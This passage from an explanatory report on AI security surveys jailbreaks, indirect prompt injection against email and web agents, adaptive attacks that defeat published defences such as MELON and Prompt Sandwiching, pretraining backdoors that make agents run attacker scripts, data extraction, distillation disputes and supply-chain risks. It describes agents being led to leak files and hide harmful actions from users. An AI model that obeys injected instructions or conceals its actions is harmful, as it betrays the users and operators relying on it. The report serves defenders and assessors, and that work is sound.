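In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks work. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a harmful request so that the model follows it instead of refusing. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than general training does, so the model may correctly interpret a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered.

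Finding a jailbreak by calculation is harder than altering an image to fool a model. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but in text has to swap whole tokens (words or parts of words), which can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a well-known gradient method that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Attackers can instead have one language model propose attempts and another judge the results, or they can try things by hand, which still works very well. They can also develop a jailbreak on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one.

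Besides refusal training, developers use filters, which are separate models that check requests and answers. Attackers can fool these too, and a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model behind it. Filters can also block legitimate work, particularly in fields such as cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask similar questions. One response is to vary the safeguards by user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards on risky biology and cybersecurity tasks. Organisations can apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in these fields.

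It is often unclear what a claimed jailbreak has achieved. SecurityWeek reported on one such claim about the earlier Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information. The company has an interest in that conclusion. Automated scoring does not remove the uncertainty, because the judge is usually another model, and Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable.

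### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, the person using the system types instructions that override the developer's, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised refund. In the indirect form, the instructions arrive in something the model reads, and the user is often the victim. The email assistant shows how the indirect form works:

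1. The software around the model puts together the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request for a summary.
2. The model asks for the mail tool. The software fetches the week's messages and adds their text, including the stranger's, to the same input.
3. The software converts all of this into one sequence of tokens. It may add markers to show where each email starts and ends, but the markers are tokens as well, and the model has only learned, imperfectly, what to make of them.
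4. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence. Its developers trained it to follow instructions, and nothing in the computation stops an instruction in an email from having the same effect as one from the user.
5. If the output is a request to open a file or send data, the software carries it out with the user's permissions. It has no record of which text led to the request.

Database programmers dealt with a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such separation, so developers can only train it to treat commands and data differently.

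The first four steps are the same for a harmless assistant and a dangerous one. If the assistant can only write summaries, the stranger can get it to leave out a warning or recommend a fraudulent site. If it can also send email, the stranger can get it to forward private messages or send copies of the attack to everyone in the user's address book. Vassilev and colleagues list all of these among attacks that researchers have demonstrated or proposed. The model may make the same mistake each time, so the assistant's permissions matter as much to an assessor as the model's error rate.

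### Published defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original tests of most of these defences, attack success rates were close to zero, but those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and revised the more promising attempts, using gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model suggested the changes. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

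The defences fall into four groups. The table gives the share of test cases in which an automated attack succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Result against adaptive attacks (Nasr and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
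| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate on a standard set of attacks, and in the team's own runs Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The attackers bypassed this defense by presenting the malicious action as a step that the request required, so a model that focused more on the request had more reason to take that step.

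MELON, a more sophisticated defence, runs the agent a second time on the same material but replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise that material. If the agent requests the same actions again, the material must have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only when the agent is not summarising, and the search found that trick quickly.

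On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants produced 265 working attacks against Spotlighting alone.

These rates don't predict how often a defence will fail in use. The attackers had large computing budgets, and against the filters they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email normally cannot. Each defence also had its own benchmark, so the 71% for PIGuard does not show that it is the best of the 12. The test does show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be the majority.

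*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier test by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks also beat each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. It attributes these failures to attackers who can see a model's gradients or work out where its decisions change. That explanation seems too narrow, since people in the competition got through with only limited feedback. The paper is more convincing when it recommends relying on things an attacker cannot easily alter, such as a record of where each piece of text came from.

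Most of this testing involved text, but some agents view web pages as images and click on them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a test for such agents. One attacker uses pop-ups and landing pages whose visible wording hides their real aim, and improves them over up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. A second attacker reuses pages developed against a different agent and never queries the target. Ten rounds is far fewer than a reinforcement-learning run would use, and probably closer to what an ordinary criminal would attempt.

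### How often agents give way

A large public competition gives a better idea of how current models differ. The security company Gray Swan runs it, offering prize money to people who attack AI systems, a practice known as red-teaming. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who attacked 13 models, most of them leading models of late 2025. In the competition's 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

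The participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded in 8,648, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results. Agents with tools were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by those operating a screen (3.1%) and those writing code (2.5%).

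These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Participants could try an attack many times and submit only the attempts they chose for judging. They made 67,634 submissions, so the same 8,648 successes amount to 12.8% of submissions. Requiring concealment also lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the concealment conditions in roughly half of those cases. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company worried about losing files.

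Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A skilled attacker can therefore develop an attack against the strongest model and expect it to work on many of the others.

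More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks against it was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's general ability.

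The attackers had some advantages over real ones, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but each attack had to work in a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of what happens in real use.

Comparing success rates across such studies can be misleading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Gray Swan competition, reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, far above 3.2%, but in only about 3.4% of attempts. The scenarios and rules also differed, so neither comparison is strong evidence about progress. Within the 2025 competition, indirect injections succeeded much more often than direct attacks, in 27.1% of sessions compared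 with 5.7%.

Newer models seem to resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks they had collected on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. A summary of the same system card by Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It is worth checking whether that rate counts attempts or scenarios before relying on it. If it counts attempts, 200 of them would yield about 0.8 successes on average.

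Attack success rates for one model can also vary widely between uses. VentureBeat compared figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the chance of a breach was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200. A company that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk for an agent that clicks through web pages.

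These figures quickly become outdated. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the results above for earlier models should not be assumed to apply to it. Gray Swan has continued its competition with new scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, followed by a three-week contest on agents in production use.

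### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

No model resists every injection, so designers can assume that some will succeed and build systems that limit the damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that use several models with different permissions, or that let a model handle untrusted material only through a narrow interface.

One such design for the email assistant would use two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan to fetch this week's messages, summarise them and show the result. The second reads the messages and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and treats the summary only as text to display. The stranger's email can still fool the second model, but the plan contains no step that opens confidential files or sends anything out, and the email cannot add one.

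This protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it is harder to get past by rewording the attack. But the stranger can still corrupt the summary, for example by making it describe a fraudulent invoice as urgent. A fixed plan also rules out some of the most useful requests, such as "deal with whatever my manager has asked for", where the next step depends on what an email contains. And the surrounding software has to enforce the restrictions correctly, which the traffic block in the ReLeak case did not do.

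Designers can loosen the plan and ask the user to approve risky actions instead. This works when the requests are rare and clearly worded, but a user who sees thirty a day will probably stop reading them.

### Attacks on availability

An attacker may only want to make a system slow, expensive or useless. The sponge examples mentioned earlier do this directly, and indirect injection is another way to do it. Vassilev and colleagues describe hidden text that gives a model a long task to do before it answers the user, tells it that it isn't allowed to use its search tool, or makes it return an empty reply.

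Agents are particularly exposed to the first of these, because a short instruction can start a long loop. An attacker can plant the instruction for almost no money on a page that thousands of agents visit. On every turn, the software normally sends the model the whole conversation so far. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens in a task of 10 turns. In a task of 100 turns, it reads 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, ignoring any discount for repeated text, the cost rises from 88 cents to about $81.

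The obvious defence is to cap the number of turns, the length of outputs, the running time and the spending on each task. Caps are easy to add and don't depend on recognising the attack. But agents now do legitimate work that takes hours, and a cap low enough to stop every attack would also stop some of that work. Limits on each account can stop a user from flooding a service with requests, but they do little when the victims' own agents send them. If the attack uses up a victim's daily allowance, the cap saves money but still leaves the victim without the service.

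Filters against prompt injection can create an availability problem. If an assistant refuses to process any batch of mail that contains a suspected attack, a stranger can block a user's morning summary by sending one suspicious message. A better design sets that message aside, tells the user, and summarises the rest.

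## Attacks on training data, models and suppliers

An attacker can weaken a model before anyone uses it, by writing some of its training data, changing its weights or tampering with software it depends on. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and copy something out of it, such as records from its training data or abilities that were expensive to create. In both cases, the model may behave normally in everyday use.

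### Poisoning that degrades a model or changes chosen answers

Poisoning means altering training data or a model so that the trained system misbehaves. The earliest poisoning attacks aimed to make a whole model useless. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail.

Suppose a spam filter is trained on 10,000 spam emails and 10,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 50 of the spam emails and 400 of the legitimate ones. The word is eight times as common in legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as a sign that a message is genuine. An attacker then sends 1,000 spam emails containing "invoice". After the next retraining, the word appears in 1,050 of 11,000 spam emails (9.5%) and still in only 4% of legitimate ones, so the filter now treats it as a sign of spam. If the attacker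 does the same with a few hundred other words common in office email, the filter will start blocking real mail, and the staff may well switch it off.

This kind of poisoned data enters when an operator collects data for training or retraining, so systems that often retrain on recent data are the most exposed. For example, operators of industrial plants retrain their attack detectors on new sensor readings because the plants slowly change. An attacker who fakes readings while the operator is collecting them can train the detector to accept a later attack as normal. When poisoning harms a model's overall performance, the operator can usually see it in standard measures of accuracy.

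Targeted poisoning happens at the same stage but changes the model's answer only on inputs the attacker has chosen. An attacker who controls the labels can add mislabelled examples that resemble the target. But often someone else assigns the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus tools label it as malicious or benign. The attacker then needs "clean-label" poisoning, which uses correctly labelled examples with small changes that shift the model's decision on the target. Researchers have tested most of these attacks only on images.

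A related attack makes the model fail on a whole group, such as people in a medical dataset who share certain features. Larger groups require more poisoned examples. If the group makes up 0.5% of the test data, getting every member wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so an auditor would have to test that group separately to notice. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cite a proof that there are limits to what defences can achieve against the group version.

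### Backdoors and the stages at which they enter

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. An attacker plants it by poisoning the training data, pairing the signal, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour they want in a set of examples. Clean data and ordinary tests rarely contain the signal, so further training on clean data tends not to remove the backdoor, and the tests tend to miss it.

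Anyone who can publish on the web may be able to plant a backdoor during pre-training. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach but often comes from contractors, crowd workers or users. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a less direct route through the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Poisoned examples train the reward model to give wrong scores when the backdoor's trigger is present, and the language model then learns from those scores. Someone with access to the finished weights can also change them directly.

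The survey also covers attacks that put a few hostile documents into a database the model searches while answering. Although researchers often call this poisoning, it has more in common with indirect prompt injection. The model's weights stay the same, and the operator can end the attack by removing the documents, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's pre-training data, often 0.1%, to poison the model. This seemed impractical for large models because they train on so much text. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against that assumption.

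In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

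The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after seeing the signal and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by the signal and a run of random tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work.

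If an attack takes a fixed 250 poisoned documents, an attacker needs the same number whether the training set contains 100 million documents or a billion. If it instead took 0.1% of the training set, the attacker would need 100,000 documents for the smaller set and a million for the larger one. In the study, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

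Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in two other settings. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German on a signal. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a signal, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

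The study does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is also easier to teach a model than carrying out a plan, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not establish that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. If a developer's crawl and filters kept one planted page in ten, the attacker would have to publish 2,500 pages to get 250 included.

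### Backdoors that make an agent act

A follow-up a year later addressed two of those gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The model doesn't have to learn anything complicated, and the attacker can decide what harm to do long after training by rewriting the script.

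The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works in a terminal. One kind of signal they tried was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent. The other was an ordinary file path that contained a particular company's name and might appear in a user's own request.

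With 0.1% poison and the ordinary signal, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command for 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and hardly changed in the next two, so the later training did not remove the backdoor. With the rare string, the final figure was 10.5%.

A request counts as a success in these rates if at least one of 32 tries produced the command. If each try had an 8% chance, 32 independent tries would produce it at least once about 93% of the time, so a high rate can go with a much lower chance per try. The measure still makes sense for an attacker who needs the command to run only once in a large company.

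The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the ordinary signal. Hu and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they haven't tested any, and three small models are weak evidence about much larger ones.

They also tested much smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests. In the same comparison, the rate was 20.0% at the full 0.1% and 0.8% at an intermediate amount. They ran each lower amount only once, so the exact figures mean little. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish study. A similar amount of poison therefore had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was an action and the model was trained further afterwards.

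The number of poisoned examples is also an incomplete measure of the threat. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) held the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed, and varied only which poisoned examples were used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Some examples duplicate each other's effect while others work better together, so an effective set is hard to find by judging examples one at a time. The team trained a second model to predict which sets would work and tested only the most promising. A developer who tests randomly chosen poison and finds a low success rate may therefore badly underestimate how often a careful attacker would succeed.

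### What checks on training data leave open

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it afterwards. A developer can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, when collecting the data and check it again before training to detect tampering in between. This check can't detect a page that was already malicious when the developer collected it. Provenance records help with such pages only if the developer uses them to exclude untrustworthy sources. Most developers would probably trust Wikipedia, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in the copies used for training.

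Developers can also filter the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method that tests each example and drops it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This can catch crude poisoning but not a backdoor that doesn't affect accuracy. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models, for example, averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Their most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, so a filter for imitation chat transcripts would have missed them.

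Filtering out enough poisoned documents to stop an attack is difficult. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into a collection of 100 million and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain, which is enough for the gibberish backdoor. To leave fewer than 100, the filter has to catch more than 96%. If it also wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, the developer loses about 100,000 good ones. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the International AI Safety Report also describes defence as far more work than planting a few hundred documents.

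Hu and colleagues cite two further results from 2026 that make filtering look even harder. In one, poisoned content got into realistic web-crawling pipelines, and in the other, the signal never had to appear openly in the training text. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by confining the agent to a closed environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. Such checks work whether the bad command comes from a backdoor or a stranger's email, but they do not help when the planted behaviour is a subtly wrong answer that a person believes.

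### Getting training data out of a model

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, finding that someone's record was used reveals that they were a patient there.

Membership inference works because models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. An attacker can measure the model's loss on a record and compare it with the loss of similar models that were not trained on that record. The comparison is important because some records are easy to predict even for models that never saw them. An unusually low loss on the target model suggests that the record was in its training data.

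How much a positive result reveals depends on how many of the people tested are members. Suppose the attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. A flagged person is a member about 91% of the time if half the people tested are members, but only about 1% of the time if one in a thousand is. An attacker who searches a whole city for the clinic's patients would therefore mostly flag the wrong people, while one who already suspects a particular colleague would learn a good deal.

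Training-data extraction recovers the training text itself. The attacker has the model generate a large amount of text and looks for passages to which it assigns a much higher probability than another model does. Both models can easily predict an ordinary sentence, but only a model that has memorised a private phone number should be able to predict it easily. Passages that appear many times in the training data are more likely to be extracted, so removing duplicates helps, though a model can also memorise text that appears only once. Vassilev and colleagues also list property inference, in which the attacker learns about the training set as a whole, such as what share of a bank's customers had defaulted.

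Developers can limit all this with differential privacy, a training method that restricts the influence of each example and adds random noise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it), and the same with the two swapped

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that someone's record is in the data, then with ε = 1 no attack on the model can make them more than 73% sure. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection. A developer that reports using differential privacy therefore reveals very little about the strength of the protection unless it also gives the value of ε.

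The guarantee covers single records, so a secret that appears in 50 emails gets much weaker protection than one that appears once. The noise also lowers accuracy. Some researchers have proposed differential privacy as a defense against poisoning too, because it limits how much any one example can affect the model. But the limit loosens quickly as examples are added. With k examples, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of up to e^(kε). For 250 poisoned documents and ε = 1 that is e^250, which is too large to rule out any attack.

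### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. The linear airport scanner from the section on evasion, which has one weight for each of its 10,000 pixels, would be very easy to copy. An attacker who can see the score could submit 10,000 images, each black except for one white pixel, and read off one weight from each. The attacker could then use this perfect copy to plan evasion attacks without sending the scanner any suspicious images.

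The weights of large language models are harder to extract, but an attacker can copy some of the models' behavior through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) uses "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" interchangeably, but the United States and China disagree about whether distilling somebody else's model is an attack.

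On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale here and to how the companies allegedly got access. They describe a grey market of proxies that hid where requests came from, premium subscriptions shared among teams, and software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

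China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry also objects to the broad regional restrictions in some American AI companies' user terms, which it considers an abuse of market power. It suspects that the advisory gives these restrictions official support.

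The first of three separate questions here is whether the distillation happened at all. The ministry had flatly denied an earlier accusation in July while also calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to the research centre CSET's introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Some distillation of American models is public record. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. A blanket denial is therefore hard to believe, but an openly published academic project is very different from a disguised industrial campaign.

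The public has mostly the agencies' word for that larger charge. The advisory lists which models each company allegedly copied and for what skills. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, object that the advisory provides no evidence. Outsiders would need account or traffic records to check the claims. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the Foreign Ministry's rejection did not address the allegations against each company or the description of how requests were routed.

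AsiaOne reports that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

A company that buys a model's answers under its own name and trains on them may be breaking a contract, but it is not attacking the AI system, because it has not bypassed any protection. If it hides its identity to get around a block, it is exploiting a weakness in the provider's access controls, and the case belongs under AI security risk. The allegations about proxies and shared accounts therefore matter most for classification, but they are also the hardest for the public to check.

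Assessors should be careful with incident databases, which can present accusations as facts. The AI-generated summary of *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, presents the alleged violation of intellectual property as a fact. The entry is good evidence that the US made the accusation, but weak evidence that it is true.

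The size of the harm is also disputed. One US official told Reuters that the US government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, data and model design. Distillation does not transfer all of the original model's abilities, and the developer still needs advanced computing power.

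Distillers can get around query limits, the obvious defence, by using many accounts. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need 27 years to make 10 million requests, but a thousand accounts would need only 10 days, and each would look like a busy but ordinary customer. The three agencies therefore recommend that providers look for unusual patterns across accounts and share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful, though a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

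### Model files, code packages and tool connectors

Most organisations that build AI products rely on outside suppliers. They download a model, install code packages and connect the result to tools that other companies run. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises one of these suppliers or poses as one, so that the victim installs the vulnerability along with the supplier's product.

A model file can contain malicious code or a backdoor in the model's weights. Some older file formats store the weights along with instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries out those instructions when someone opens the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords, and they will run even if nobody uses the model. Newer formats that store only numbers remove this danger, but they do not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

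Compromised code packages are an older problem that AI systems share with other software. A product may use hundreds of packages, many of them required by other packages rather than chosen by its developers. An attacker can take over a maintainer's account and publish a harmful update, or publish a harmful package under a name similar to a popular one's. Coding assistants have added another opening because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices a name that comes up often can publish a harmful package under it. If a product used 200 packages and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 18%.

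Tool connectors are programs that let an agent use an outside service such as a mail system or a database. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard whose own software kit was found to have a flaw in September 2026. Each connector includes a written description of its tools, which the model reads along with the rest of its input. An attacker who controls a connector can therefore put a prompt injection in that description. If the connector also holds the user's login details, the attacker can misuse them without fooling the model. Many connectors run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change what they do after the customer has inspected and approved them.

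Public records give a buyer limited help in spotting a bad supplier. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the databases that security teams could use. AVID, an open database of AI weaknesses, has categories for compromised models and software, but the review found only 40 vulnerability entries and 10 reports on its site. A supplier's absence from AVID is therefore weak evidence that the supplier is safe.

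A developer can compute a hash of a model file and sign it with a secret key, so that customers can check the signature before loading the file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. But if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature. An attacker who steals the key can also sign malicious files. For packages, customers can fix the exact version they use and review each update, but this delays security patches as well as harmful changes. Customers can't fix the version of a connector that runs on someone else's computer, so they have to rely on giving it as few permissions as possible.

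### How long each weakness can lie unused

The term "fast-moving" for attacks on AI systems fits some of these types better than others. The times in the table are inferred from how each attack works, not measured.

| Attack | When harm starts | How long the weakness can lie unused |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that degrades a model | When the retrained model goes into use | Usually hours to weeks |
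| Targeted poisoning | When the chosen input arrives | Months or years |
| Backdoor | When the signal appears | The life of the model and of others built from it |
| Membership inference and data extraction | When someone runs the queries | As long as anyone can query the model or has a copy |
| Model extraction | As the copied answers accumulate | From no time at all to the whole period of access |
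| Harmful model file or package | When someone loads or installs it, or later if the code waits | Years in a public store |
| Hostile tool connector | When the agent reads its description or its owner changes it | Until that day, which may never come |

A backdoor can still have a very short onset. If an agent encounters the signal at 10:00 and runs the harmful command at 10:01, the onset is one minute, even if the attacker published the poisoned documents two years earlier. The harm is fast, but calling the risk fast would be misleading because the developer had two years to find the weakness. The delay also makes the attack harder to investigate. A company that keeps its records for 90 days will have no trace of how the poisoned documents got in, and by then it may have built several other products on the same model.

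The attack in Hu and colleagues' experiment was also only partly external. The attacker's documents came from outside, but a user's normal request on the user's own computer triggered the harm. Blocking outside messages at the time of the request would not have prevented it.

Model extraction is the hardest of these attacks to describe as fast. The US agencies allege campaigns that had run for nearly two years when they issued their advisory, and no single request would have done noticeable damage. If onset were measured to the first copied answer, it would be a few seconds, but that figure would not help a provider decide how urgently to respond.

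## Cases timed from weakness to repair

Only dated cases can show how long a weakness actually lay unused and how quickly harm followed. Published accounts seldom give every date, so it helps to decide in advance which ones to look for. Five are enough for most cases:

1. *Introduced*: the weakness first exists in a system that people use.
2. *Discovered*: someone who would want it repaired finds it.
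3. *Used*: an attacker exploits it for the first time.
4. *Harm detected*: the operator or a victim notices the harm.
5. *Repair in place*: the people who had the weakness no longer have it.

The points do not always come in this order. An attacker may use a weakness that no defender knows about, and somebody investigating the harm often discovers it afterward.

Suppose a company switches on its email assistant on 1 March, and a researcher finds a weakness in it on 10 April. At 9:00 on 20 April, a stranger's message reaches a worker's inbox. The worker asks the assistant for a summary at 11:00, and it leaks company files. The company notices on 2 May and installs a repair on 5 May. The weakness was dormant for 50 days, from its introduction to its first use. The onset, from the message's arrival to the leak, took two hours, and the company noticed 12 days later. The repair came 25 days after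 the researcher's discovery and 65 days after the weakness was introduced.

The timeline includes when someone noticed the harm but not when it began, so the onset has to come from other records, in this case the mail server's. If an investigator knows only the dates of use and detection, the gap between them is an upper limit on the onset. Here that limit would be 12 days, far longer than the actual onset of two hours.

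Discoverers usually publish the date they told the vendor, so they may have found the flaw earlier. When a date is missing, version numbers can also help date the flaw, because a flaw in one version must be at least as old as the next version. Recording "no known use" as "never used" would be a mistake, because a theft may leave no trace.

### Tay: harm within hours

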